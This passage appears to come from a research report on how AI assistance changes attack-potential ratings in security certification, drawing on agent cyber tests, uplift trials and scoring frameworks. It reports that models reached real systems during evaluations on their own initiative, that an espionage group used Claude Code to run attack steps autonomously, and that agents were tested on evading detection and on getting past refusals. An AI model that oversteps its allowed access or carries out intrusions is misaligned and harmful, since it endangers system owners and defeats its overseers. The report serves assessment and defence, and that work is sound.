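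Waligóra concludes that a non-expert with a language model can carry out such attacks. The study supports this only indirectly, because it measured the model's independence by how many examples the model needed and didn't compare novices with and without the model. Waligóra also set up the equipment and wrote the control software before the models started, and both tasks took skill.

Newer models would presumably do the computer work much better. In one of Irregular's case studies, GPT-6 Astra found a way for an app on a modern, fully updated mobile device to alter text messages it had permission only to read. The model had to reverse engineer parts of the phone's system software, a skill that could also help attackers manage without protected design information. However, this was a software flaw, and the work didn't require using probes, opening chip packages or measuring power consumption.

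The two studies suggest that AI shortens planning, programming, reverse engineering and interpreting data. Neither gives reason to think it shortens the physical steps. Attackers still have to obtain samples, remove packaging without ruining the chip, position a probe and wait for the instruments. A language model can't make a focused ion beam station cheaper, although its advice might help someone learn to operate one. Better analysis could also save laboratory time by reducing the number of measurements an attack needs.

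Physical steps limit how much time AI can save in a hardware attack. Suppose an attack takes ten working days in the laboratory and ten days of analysis, and an AI tool makes the analysis ten times faster. The attack then takes 11 days instead of 20. Both fall in the smartcard table's band of less than one month, so the score for time wouldn't change. Even if the analysis were instant, the laboratory work would still take ten days. A software attack has no such minimum, because an agent can work on every part of it.

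### What the agent tests leave out

Zero Energy had automated security controls, but nobody was watching the network and responding. According to Thesis9, the test therefore doesn't show whether an agent could avoid detection, keep its access or cause real damage. This matters because stealth seems to be improving more slowly than other skills. On Irregular's short tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% for finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but 52% for evasion, up from 51%.

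Active defenders can greatly reduce attacking agents' success. Alias Robotics, which sells AI security tools, reports that attacking agents succeeded every time on its cyber ranges until it added AI-driven defenders, after which their success rate fell to between 0 and 55%. The company has an interest in publishing such a result, and the wide spread suggests that much depends on the network and the defender. Still, the result shows that a perfect score on an undefended range can greatly overstate how well an agent would do against active defenders.

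A mistake in the set-up of Zero Energy also gave the agents more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no login details, but AISI says they effectively began as attackers who already had a foothold. The range was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud services or real users, which left fewer ways in but also less to search. AISI plans to test attacks from outside the network separately from attacks that start inside it. It still calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because it thinks the models could do more than the test required.

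Many tests also give the agent more information than a real attacker would have. In AISI's earlier ranges, the designers had placed the vulnerabilities, so an agent that kept looking would eventually find one. Zero Energy and FrontierCyber removed that help but still provided a clear goal and a way to check whether the agent had reached it. Irregular's browser challenge was also easier than a real attack, because the testers had switched off the sandbox that isolates web content from the rest of the computer. An attacker would need another vulnerability to take over an ordinary browser.

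The published assessments seem to disagree about how well-protected a target GPT-6 Astra can defeat. Irregular observed no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets", but AISI says its results support OpenAI's decision to place the Astra models at the "Critical" level of cyber capability. A model reaches that level if it can either exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from only a high-level goal. AISI's evidence concerns the second criterion.

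Both assessments could be right if the two organisations mean different things by "hardened". The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers use words such as "hardened" and "state of the art" in their thresholds, though there is little consensus on what counts as best practice. A network with many standard precautions may be harder to break into than most office networks and still much easier than the most secure products on the market. Certifiers avoid some of this ambiguity because each AVA_VAN level corresponds to a range of points, but no published agent test rates its targets on that scale.

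### Official assessments and real attacks

*Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), written by experts convened by the US National Academies, predicts that AI will probably help attackers more than defenders in the near term. AI can reduce the expertise attackers need and let them find targets and vulnerabilities in fewer steps and less time. Defenders find it harder to save time on checking alerts and installing patches, because they have to coordinate several teams and avoid breaking systems that people rely on. The experts think continuous AI-driven defence could reverse the advantage over the longer term.

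They also found no widely accepted way to evaluate AI's cyber capabilities or track how they change. This makes ratings hard to adjust, because certifiers can look up the price of an instrument but have no comparable figure for how much expertise or time a new model saves.

On 22 June 2026, the heads of six cyber security agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued a joint warning about frontier AI. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes its central claim: "The timeline is not years, it is months." According to *The Five Eyes AI Shift in Cyber Risk Statement* (IOActive, 2026), the agencies warned that AI is shortening the time between discovering a vulnerability and exploiting it. The joint warning contains no new technical detail, so it is better evidence of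 how worried the agencies are than of how much faster attacks have become.

For several months afterwards, the agencies' own observations were mixed. Software makers were fixing vulnerabilities at record rates, and Linux kernel developers alone patched more than a thousand in one month. Yet on 3 November, Martin reported that experts had not seen a corresponding rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, the NCSC announced "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Both reports can be true, because attackers can use AI in more of their attacks without exploiting many of the newly discovered vulnerabilities.

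The NCSC's description of the incidents supports that reading. According to the NCSC, none of the weaknesses involved are new, and the agents' tools give a typical attacker no new capability. So far, AI has instead increased attackers' speed, scale and persistence, and reduced their costs. One hacking framework, Artex, was reportedly involved in an attack on the European Commission. IOActive describes logs from June showing that a single operator ran more than 1,000 agent sessions against at least 14 companies.

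*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also reached real systems during security evaluations over the summer, either by accident or on their own initiative. In most cases they got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials. These attacks were already easy, so their ratings could not fall much further. Ratings would change more for products whose security depends on months of expert work, but the incidents that the NCSC describes don't yet include an attack on such a product.

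## What trials with human participants show about expertise

The agent tests measure what a model can do by itself. To score expertise, an evaluator needs to know how skilled a person must be to carry out an attack with the model's help. Researchers study this with uplift trials. The main ones so far cover biology, hacking and programming, but not attacks on chips.

### How an uplift trial works

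Researchers recruit people of known skill and randomly assign them to two groups. One group gets the AI tool, and the other gets ordinary resources, usually the internet. Everyone attempts the same task, and the researchers record who finishes, how good the work is and how long it takes. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may also be more skilled or motivated. Ideally, the graders don't know which group produced the work.

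Most trials compare novices who have AI with novices who don't. This can show that AI helps, but not whether a layman with AI works at the level of a proficient person or an expert. To determine that, an evaluator would also need results from proficient people and experts on the same task. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends that developers publish scores for people alone, AI alone and the two together, with confidence intervals. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026), researchers recorded how people used AI in a 24-hour hacking contest. They also ran autonomous agents on the same new challenges, which gives the AI-alone score.

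Researchers can't recruit terrorists, so they have to guess which of an attacker's characteristics matter. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed reporting standard, notes that employees of AI companies may be more technically sophisticated than many attackers. Long tasks also make large samples hard to get. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot study, after which the researchers gave up on statistical tests and argued for describing in detail how AI changes people's behaviour. Such descriptions would suit certifiers, who define expertise by what a person can do, but the descriptions can't show what the same people would have managed without AI.

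*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label because the word implies an improvement that the evidence doesn't always support.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

The research organisation Active Site ran the largest laboratory trial, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026). The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that model a sensitive laboratory workflow. They received no protocols and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. All could use the internet, and 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off.

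Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of these rates is 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have had any effect from cutting the success rate by about three quarters to more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

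The partial results look better for AI. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days earlier on average, in an analysis that included people who never succeeded. Across the later tasks, the AI group had higher completion rates at 21 of 22 monitored steps. Hong and colleagues also pooled all the tasks in an analysis they hadn't planned in advance, and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI probably helped novices get further, but few became able to do the whole job.

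This surprised most of the people who had tried to predict it. Subject experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction) had expected success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they also associated a fivefold uplift in a future trial with only a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

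### Novices answering biology questions on a computer

Models from the same period helped novices much more with computer-based work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study for the AI company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, Zhang, Knight and colleagues tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems. Ten had no science background and worked through many questions, alternating between working with and without AI. The other 47 had science backgrounds and could program, and each typically did one longer task, either with AI or without.

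Average accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to just over 17% with it. The headline claim is that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, but this figure is an odds ratio:

odds ratio = [*p*<sub>1</sub> / (1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)] ÷ [*p*<sub>0</sub> / (1 − *p*<sub>0</sub>)]

where *p*<sub>1</sub> is accuracy with AI and *p*<sub>0</sub> is accuracy without it. The rounded percentages give an odds ratio of 3.9, while accuracy itself rose about 3.4-fold. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 2.63 to 6.87, so the improvement is well supported whichever way one expresses it.

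Zhang and colleagues also had expert scores for four of the problem sets, and novices with AI beat the experts on three. On a virology test, for example, novices with AI scored 27.7%, experts 22.2% and novices without AI 5.1%. Evaluators need this kind of comparison, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while novices had ample time. The experts might have done better with more time. AI also made no clear difference on one long virology problem, for which participants had already received the key research paper. If finding the right source is the hard part, providing it removes much of what AI could add.

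### Anthropic's trials with trained biologists

Developers run smaller trials of their own and publish the results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave biologists with PhD-level training 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult but already published laboratory procedure. Graders counted how many of 18 possible critical failures each protocol contained, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

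The 12 people who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, and the 10 who used the older Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. Anthropic reports that the Mythos group did significantly better than the six people who had only the internet. Nobody produced a complete protocol. An earlier group using the still older Opus 4.5 did better than the Opus 4.6 group, averaging 5.6. This may be because the Opus 4.5 group had four days instead of three to fit in the 16 hours, or it may be chance, since the samples are small.

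Anthropic's later exercises provide more direct evidence about expertise. Each team paired a biologist with an expert in using language models, and had 16 hours to design a way of protecting a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. Some of the biologists specialised in plant disease, and the others were general microbiologists with PhDs. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that, with Claude Mythos 5, two of the three generalist teams outperformed all three specialist teams. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI, but no team worked without AI to test that estimate.

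When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1, two specialist teams scored slightly higher than three generalist teams. The graders still couldn't reliably tell which kind of team had written a plan, and a generalist team got the highest score for innovation. Both exercises suggest that AI narrows the gap between generalists and specialists in planning, but each had only five or six teams, too few to measure by how much.

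### Trials of people learning to hack

The UK AI Security Institute commissioned RAND to run a randomised cyber trial, reported in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). Half of the 157 participants got access to leading 2025 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The participants ranged from novices to people with technical backgrounds, and all attempted hacking challenges that included three complete attack chains.

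Almost no participants completed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and by 5 points for technical participants, but the estimates for the chains were generally not statistically significant. Novices gained most on the opening questions. Aguirre and colleagues think AI gave novices some basic skills and enough motivation to continue, rather than improving their work at every stage.

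Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster. These estimates weren't significant either, and they include only people who finished. If AI lets weaker participants finish, the finishers with AI would be less skilled on average than those without it, despite random assignment, and the true time saving could be larger than the measured one. Active Site's time analysis avoids this problem because it also counts people who failed.

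Contests have more participants but don't randomly assign who uses AI. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes a contest in which about 73% of 120 teams using AI agents solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of 958 human-only teams. The advantage was largest among lower-ranked teams. Teams registered as either AI or human-only, so the AI teams may also have been more serious competitors.

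Both results fit the idea that AI helps less skilled people most. In Anthropic's chemistry tests of Mythos 5, however, the model gave more useful help to people who already had more expertise. Who benefits most may depend on the task. Beginners gain a lot from help with easy challenges that experts would solve anyway, while experts may get more out of a model on problems that neither group could solve alone.

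### Felt and measured time savings

People who use AI can misjudge how much time it saves them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tested this in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer). Economists and machine-learning experts had predicted savings of 39% and 38%, respectively.

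METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the original trial now took 18% less time with AI, and 47 new ones took 4% less. Both confidence intervals extend to a 9% slowdown. METR (2026) considers the data unreliable because developers increasingly refused to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had left out tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and METR had also cut developers' pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Some developers ran several agents at once and couldn't say how long each task had taken. METR thinks the true time saving is probably larger than it measured.

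People's own estimates of AI's benefit have meanwhile kept rising. Respondents to a METR (2026) survey thought AI had made their work worth 1.3 times as much in March 2025 and twice as much in March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew about the earlier gap between felt and measured savings.

Even an accurate estimate of the time AI saves on one task can exaggerate the overall gain. METR (2026) gives an example in which AI cuts the time for a task by 80%, making it five times faster. If the affected tasks have a weight of 0.11 in total output, the overall gain is about 0.11 × ln 5, or roughly 17%. METR thinks even this is probably too high, because the requests people give to a chatbot aren't typical of the broader category of work they belong to.

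Certifiers should take the developers' error seriously, because ratings rest on expert judgement. If a laboratory asked its staff how much time AI saves attackers, they could misjudge the amount, or even believe that AI saves time when it slows attackers down. The 2025 result is too old to use as an estimate of how much time current tools save.

### Why the results differ

| Trial | Participants | Task | Models | Safeguards |
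|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Novices | Laboratory work | Mid-2025 | Classifiers off |
| Zhang and colleagues | Novices | Biology problems on a computer | Mid-2025 | On |
| Aguirre and colleagues | Novices and technical people | Hacking challenges | 2025 | On |
| Anthropic, protocol trial | Biologists with PhD-level training | Written protocol | Early 2026 | Removed for Mythos Preview |

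The two novice biology trials used models from the same few months, so better models can't explain why AI helped so much more on the computer than in the laboratory. Physical work seems to explain much of the difference. In the laboratory, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because handling equipment and judging cells by eye are easier to show than to describe. Attackers who have to position a probe or open a chip's package may face the same difficulty. The trials also measured success differently. Active Site required people to complete a chain of tasks, while Zhang and colleagues scored separate answers.

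Participants' skill with the model matters too. On one set of molecular biology questions, AI alone scored 49%, while novices using AI scored 25%, apparently because they overruled good answers or asked the wrong questions. In Active Site's trial, 40% of people with AI never uploaded a photo of their work, although people who used the models more did not succeed more often at cell culture. One of the trial's co-authors, writing for METR (2026), explains that a trial like this measures the model's ability combined with the participants' ability to use it. A weak result may therefore be due more to the users than to the model.

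Safeguards hindered AI users more in some trials than in others. Half of the AI users in RAND's trial met refusals, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up requests. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6% of AI users gave no sign of difficulty with safeguards. An attacker with an open model or a working jailbreak wouldn't face refusals, so trials with safeguards on may understate what such an attacker could do.

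The results of all these trials also go out of date quickly. Active Site's trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and developers launched four new frontier models while it was running. RAND's results went out of date even faster. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers using simple prompts and publicly available agents solved every challenge from RAND's trial in under an hour each, for less than $20 in total. The trial's finding that novices can't complete the harder chains therefore no longer holds for those challenges.

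### From a group average to a class of expertise

The smartcard rules set no success rate at which a lower class of expertise becomes sufficient, so an evaluator can't determine the required expertise directly from a group's average. Five novices in Active Site's trial completed the core tasks with only the internet. An evaluator who counted any success would conclude that the work never required more than a novice, while one who used the average would conclude that novices can't do it even with AI.

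A 5% success rate could mean that every novice has a 5% chance on each attempt, or that one in twenty has an unusual aptitude the others lack. In the first case, a novice could make up for failures by trying again, and the attack would take more time but no more skill. In the second, repeated attempts wouldn't help most people. Researchers would have to test the same people several times to tell these cases apart.

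The kind of task matters as much as the success rate. Most of these trials used published procedures, questions with known answers or challenges built to be solvable. Success on them would be good evidence that a layman with AI can do a proficient person's work, but weaker evidence that the layman can adapt and innovate as an expert would. Active Site's novices did worst where they had to make more technical choices themselves. In one task, the models often recommended the wrong materials, and people with AI chose correctly about as often as those without. The only monitored step at which the AI group did worse than the group without AI was completing that task.

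Anthropic's crop exercises did require a new design. The generalists already had PhDs, so the results apply to the gap between proficient people and experts, not to laymen. The specialists also used AI, but the comparison is still informative if AI doesn't make specialists worse, because generalists who match specialists who use AI would then at least match specialists who don't. That assumption can fail, as it did in METR's first developer trial, where AI slowed down experienced developers working on familiar projects.

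The language-model experts on those teams complicate the comparison further. The smartcard rules treat operating a complex, poorly documented machine as expert work. If getting good work from a model takes as much skill, a generalist working with an AI specialist has replaced one kind of expertise with another.

Recognising mistakes seems to be the part of expertise that AI replaces least well. Anthropic found that users who knew how to challenge Mythos 5.1 caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward. In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices with AI who said they were 100% confident were right only about 45% of the time. This weakness may matter less in attacks on software, because it is often obvious at once that an attempt has failed. A layman or the agent can then try something else without understanding the mistake. In an attack on a chip, a wrong setting may destroy the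 sample, and an attacker who can't tell why will need more samples as well as more time.

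## Published ways of rating attackers who use AI

No certification scheme appears to have published rules for rating attackers who use AI. Certifiers have started to discuss this, but the worked-out methods come from university researchers and AI developers, who developed them to rank software flaws, test models or find dangerous customers.

### What certifiers and laboratories have said

GlobalPlatform's attack experts have at least listed AI as a topic. O'Donoghue's slides from May 2026 set out what attackers need to find and exploit a software vulnerability, and they include "Agentic AI (new topic)" under time but don't mention AI under expertise or tools. This suggests that the group expects agents mainly to shorten attacks, though one line on a slide is weak evidence. The agent tests suggest that agents also replace some expertise.

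Under the same heading, O'Donoghue asks whether evaluators should count reverse engineering as time instead of scoring knowledge of the product. At present, an AI agent that quickly works out a program's design could lower the scores for both time and knowledge, because attackers would work faster and wouldn't need protected design documents. If reverse engineering counted only as time, the agent would lower only the time score.

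Thales runs an evaluation laboratory in Toulouse, where AI specialists test customers' products against known AI-assisted attacks and devise new ones. In Thales' *How can we guarantee product resilience in the face of AI-assisted cyberattacks?*, the security assessor Gabriel Zaid says AI can automatically solve problems that used to require expertise in several disciplines. Some attacks rated "multiple experts" in the smartcard table may therefore no longer belong at that level. Thales doesn't explain how it rates AI-assisted attacks or give an example of a changed rating. But products that withstand its tests can receive certificates from ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, so these attacks already affect which products pass.

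The International Common Criteria Conference (ICCC), an annual meeting of certifiers, laboratories and manufacturers, held a panel on the subject in Rome in autumn 2026, led by the coordinator of Italy's certification body. The panel's announcement, ICCC's *AI Cybersecurity Evaluation*, lists the "calculation of attack potential" among the things AI is reshaping, but doesn't say whether the tables need revision. The 2025 programme had a session on AI and a talk on attack potential and vulnerability scores, but none of its titles referred to attackers who use AI.

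Officials of Italy's cybersecurity agency gave two talks in Rome. In the summary of ICCC's *A New Way (Undiscovered) to Evaluate, Certify and Maintain Products* (2026), Gaetano Cavarretta and Massimiliano Orazi warn that attackers use AI to compare a patched program with the vulnerable version in minutes, so patching a certified product may help them find weaknesses. Mirko Malacario, whose proposal for automating attack-potential estimates came up earlier, spoke about certification as a whole. In his summary of ICCC's *Rethinking the Common Criteria Certifications in the Artificial Intelligence Era* (2026), he favours letting roles and processes evolve rather than replacing them.

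Most of the other AI talks on the 2026 ICCC programme were about AI inside certified products or AI as an aid to evaluators. For example, ANSSI and the laboratory Serma presented a French proposal for evaluating products that contain AI.

A planned standard, ISO/IEC 25959, "Application of attack potential to deep learning-based technology", also treats AI as the target. According to ICCC's *Evaluation of AI-Based Technology* (2026), eight editors from China, Korea, Japan and the US are writing attack scenarios, such as poisoning training data, and developing metrics for the attack potential each one requires. They plan to cover language models and agents. Attackers in these scenarios could use AI too, but it's unclear from the summary whether the editors assume they do.

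Germany's BSI already has guidelines for one AI technique, machine learning in side-channel attacks. BSI's *Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Cryptography* says the best results generally come from combining machine learning with expert knowledge of where a system might leak information. In 2018, a BSI team won two categories of a contest to recover a cipher key from power measurements, using a neural network and a SAT solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of logical conditions. The team won again in 2020 with an adapted network, this time against a specially protected cipher. These results support keeping the expertise score high for such attacks, because specialists achieved them. But the team used purpose-built networks, and general-purpose agents might need less expert guidance.

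ENISA drafted the current version of its smartcard rules in early 2025, before most of the agent results. CERT-EU, the team that helps protect EU institutions, has since published *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now*, in which it reports building its own AI-powered pipeline for penetration testing. CERT-EU doesn't certify products, and its advice concerns defence, not ratings.

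### The Graph of Effort

*Graph of Effort* (Mehra, Aßmuth and Prieß, 2025) is the most explicit proposal for scoring attackers' use of AI. It estimates how hard it would be to use AI against a particular software vulnerability, so that a security team can decide which vulnerabilities to deal with first.

The analyst divides an attack into four stages: reconnaissance (finding targets), weaponisation (preparing the malicious input), delivery and exploitation. For each stage, the analyst asks up to three questions, stopping at the first "yes".

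| Question about the stage | Score if the answer is yes |
|---|---|
| Do ready-made AI tools or models exist for it? | 0 |
| Do data sets or training set-ups exist for building a model? | 1 |
| Can attackers generate training data automatically? | 2 |

If every answer is "no", the stage scores 3. The vulnerability's overall score is the lowest of the four:

GOE = min(*s*<sub>1</sub>, *s*<sub>2</sub>, *s*<sub>3</sub>, *s*<sub>4</sub>)

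A low score means attackers can easily use AI. The analyst can leave out stages that don't apply.

Mehra and colleagues work through two examples. In one, an attacker can manipulate a service-desk program's database through its login page. They know of no AI tool for finding websites that run the program, but a web crawler could gather training data, so reconnaissance scores 2. Language models can help write and send the malicious request, so weaponisation and delivery score 0. They skip exploitation, and the overall score is 0.

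In the other example, someone with local access can crash a network switch with one command. Finding an organisation that has this switch takes physical access or inside contacts, so reconnaissance scores 3. Mehra and colleagues skip the other stages, which makes the overall score 3. CVSS 4.0 gives the two vulnerabilities almost the same score, 6.9 and 6.8, so the Graph of Effort separates two cases that CVSS barely distinguishes.

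However, the difference between the two scores depends on which stages the analyst skips. In the first example, Mehra and colleagues admit that preparing the request doesn't require AI, but they score the stage 0 because a language model could do it. A language model could write the command for the switch just as easily, but they skip that stage because training an AI for it seems unreasonable. Elsewhere, they give simple rule-based automation a score of 0. If they had applied that rule to the skipped stage, both vulnerabilities would have received 0.

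Taking the minimum is a more serious weakness, because it rates an attack by its easiest stage even though the attacker has to get through every stage. An attack with one automated stage and three that take months would score 0. Common Criteria also bases ratings on the least effort, but it compares complete attacks. Mehra and colleagues argue that one stage open to AI affects the exposure of the whole vulnerability, and they allow analysts to use a weighted average instead.

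They also assume an attacker with unlimited resources, full knowledge of the vulnerability and the skill to train AI models, but little time before a patch appears. This avoids underestimating attackers, but it means the score can't show whether AI lets a less skilled person carry out the attack.

The questions about training data quickly became outdated. Now that general-purpose agents can break into simulated company networks, attackers rarely need to train a separate model for each stage, and many vulnerabilities would score 0. Mehra and colleagues expected tied scores and recommend using their score with CVSS. They also say field research still has to establish whether the score reflects how attackers use AI.

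### The "Automatable" field in CVSS 4.0

CVSS 4.0 has an optional supplemental metric for automation, called "Automatable". Mehra and colleagues point out that it covers automation in general, not AI in particular, so a simple script could qualify as well as an AI agent. The base score doesn't include this metric, so two vulnerabilities can have the same base score even if attackers can automate attacks on only one of them.

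The field also can't show how much time or money the automation takes. A flaw that an agent exploits in a minute for a few cents could get the same value as one that takes a day and several hundred dollars. Mehra and colleagues suggest adding their score to CVSS through this field, but leave open how much an attack's suitability for AI should raise the CVSS score.

### Google DeepMind's attack-chain framework

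Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) argue in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* that AI's main danger in cybersecurity is that it could drastically reduce the time, money or skill needed for previously demanding stages of an attack. They propose tracking these requirements across a "basket" of typical attacks, much as economists track inflation with a basket of goods.

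The researchers analysed more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, together with data on other incidents, and chose seven types of attack, including phishing, malware and attacks on previously unknown flaws. They then look for each attack's bottlenecks, the stages that take a large share of the effort. They test AI models on tasks from those stages and aim to combine the results into a "cost differential score".

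Of these steps, the search for bottlenecks is the closest to attack potential. Ten offensive security experts at Google estimated what it would take to repeat 13 well-known attacks, such as WannaCry and Stuxnet. They had to assume that a Google expert of median skill would do the work without AI tools. For each stage, they estimated a range of working days and direct spending and stated their confidence. One or two experts estimated each attack, and each expert then reviewed a colleague's figures or received feedback. Rodriguez and colleagues converted the days into dollars using a salary of $500,000 and defined a bottleneck as any stage that made up at least 10% of the total cost.

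| Stage | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of resources |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19.2% |
| Weaponisation | 9 | 35.9% |
| Delivery | 4 | 8.3% |
| Exploitation | 4 | 9.8% |
| Installation | 2 | 3.2% |
| Command and control | 3 | 6.4% |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 17.6% |

These shares limit how much AI can save by speeding up one stage. If AI removed all the work of weaponisation, it would save about 36% of the resources an average attack takes. Removing all the work of installation would save only about 3%. The sample is so small that a single attack can change the shares considerably. Without the SolarWinds intrusion, the share for actions on objectives, the stage in which attackers carry out their goal, falls from 17.6% to 11%.

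To test models, Rodriguez and colleagues selected 50 unpublished hacking challenges that match the bottlenecks. They suggest measuring how long the AI takes compared with a person, how reliably it succeeds, how much skill its user still needs and how easily it can repeat the task on other targets. They published success rates. Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of the 50 challenges, but the model is too old for this result to show what attackers can do now.

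Gemini succeeded on 40% of tasks that involved avoiding detection but only 6.25% of those that involved exploiting vulnerabilities. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra did much better at exploitation than at evasion. The comparison is rough because the two sets of challenges differ, but it suggests that certifiers shouldn't assume AI will always help most with the same stages of an attack.

A success rate also doesn't measure how much an attacker saves. If an AI model solves 40% of the tasks in a stage, the stage could take a tenth of the usual time or nearly all of it, depending on how much work the remaining tasks take. Rodriguez and colleagues map potential savings by stage but don't give a formula for the cost differential score.

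The Golden Gate Institute's *Attack Chain Analyses* acknowledges that this work is far more detailed than its own, but criticises it for leaving out how defenders will respond and "softer" skills such as money laundering. These omissions matter more for predicting the number of attacks than for rating attack potential, which covers neither defenders' future responses nor what thieves do with the proceeds.

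### Anthropic's scores for malicious users

In Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched 13,873 observed actions to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques, and gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100.

The score is the sum of three parts: the user's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm requested, and the observed or potential impact. Traditional risk formulas multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so the result is zero if any of them is zero. Guru and colleagues add the parts so that incomplete cases still get a score. Their examples include a novice who means no harm but accidentally produces a dangerous exploit, and someone who has written working malware but, as far as Anthropic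 knows, hasn't used it yet.

Certifiers also add up points, but their points measure the effort an attack requires, so a high total means the product is harder to attack. In Anthropic's system, a high total marks a user who deserves attention, and Guru and colleagues say the total doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed. Anthropic's total also reflects intent and impact, which attack potential leaves out.

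Some traditional signs of a dangerous attacker were poor guides to the score. The number of techniques a user used had a correlation of only 0.27 with the score (1 is a perfect match), and technical skill had a correlation of 0.28 with the rest of the score. The median user got help with 16 techniques, a range that Guru and colleagues say might have indicated a well-resourced group five years earlier.

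The users with the highest scores tended to want help inside networks they had already entered. The 54 who used Claude to move from one computer to another averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. The difference may partly reflect the scoring method, because Guru and colleagues say they give the highest risk weights to techniques of this kind.

Their most useful finding for certifiers concerns scaffolding, the software that attackers build around a model to let it use tools and carry out many steps. One group, whose espionage campaign Anthropic reported in November 2025, scored 100 with only 30 techniques, while several low-scoring users used more. The group had connected Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to ordinary hacking tools, so the model carried out the steps itself and decided what to do next. Using an agent didn't by itself set attackers apart, since about 80% of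 the accounts misused Claude Code and those that used only a chat interface had similar risk profiles.

The evidence that scaffolding matters comes largely from this one group. The sample also contains only people whom Anthropic caught and whose activity it could describe in enough detail. The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33% in the first half of the study to 56% in the second, but Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may have contributed. If they are right about scaffolding, an evaluator can't judge an AI-assisted attacker by the model alone, because the same model could fail at an attack in one set-up and complete it in another.

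### Keeping the tables and re-estimating the factors

The simplest change would be to keep the tables and estimate each factor for an attacker who has current AI tools. Malacario's preference for evolution, Thales's tests and GlobalPlatform's decision to count agents under the time factor all fit this approach, but none of the three states it as a rule for rating. Certifiers handled machine learning in side-channel attacks in much the same way, and the maturity rule already lets a rating fall as attackers improve.

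It is difficult to decide which AI to assume the attacker has. If evaluators assume the best model in existence, they may lower a rating because of a tool that only approved users can get. If they assume the best downloadable model, they ignore attackers who have jailbroken a better one. Either assumption could be out of date within months. RAND's attacker classes also don't specify which AI the attacker has. Mehra and colleagues avoid the question by giving the attacker unlimited resources, and the experts in Google DeepMind's survey avoided it by assuming no AI.

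Evaluators would also have to specify the scaffolding, how many attempts the agent gets and how much computing power it can use. Two laboratories could choose differently and reach different ratings for the same attack. ICCC's *Real-World Applications of AI in Common Criteria* (2026), the summary of a talk by a manager at the German laboratory TÜVIT, stresses that Common Criteria places high demands on reproducibility. The talk concerned AI tools for laboratories and manufacturers, but a rating that depends on how an agent happened to perform would also be hard to reproduce. Relying on expert judgement instead is also risky, as METR's first developer trial showed.

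### Counting AI as equipment

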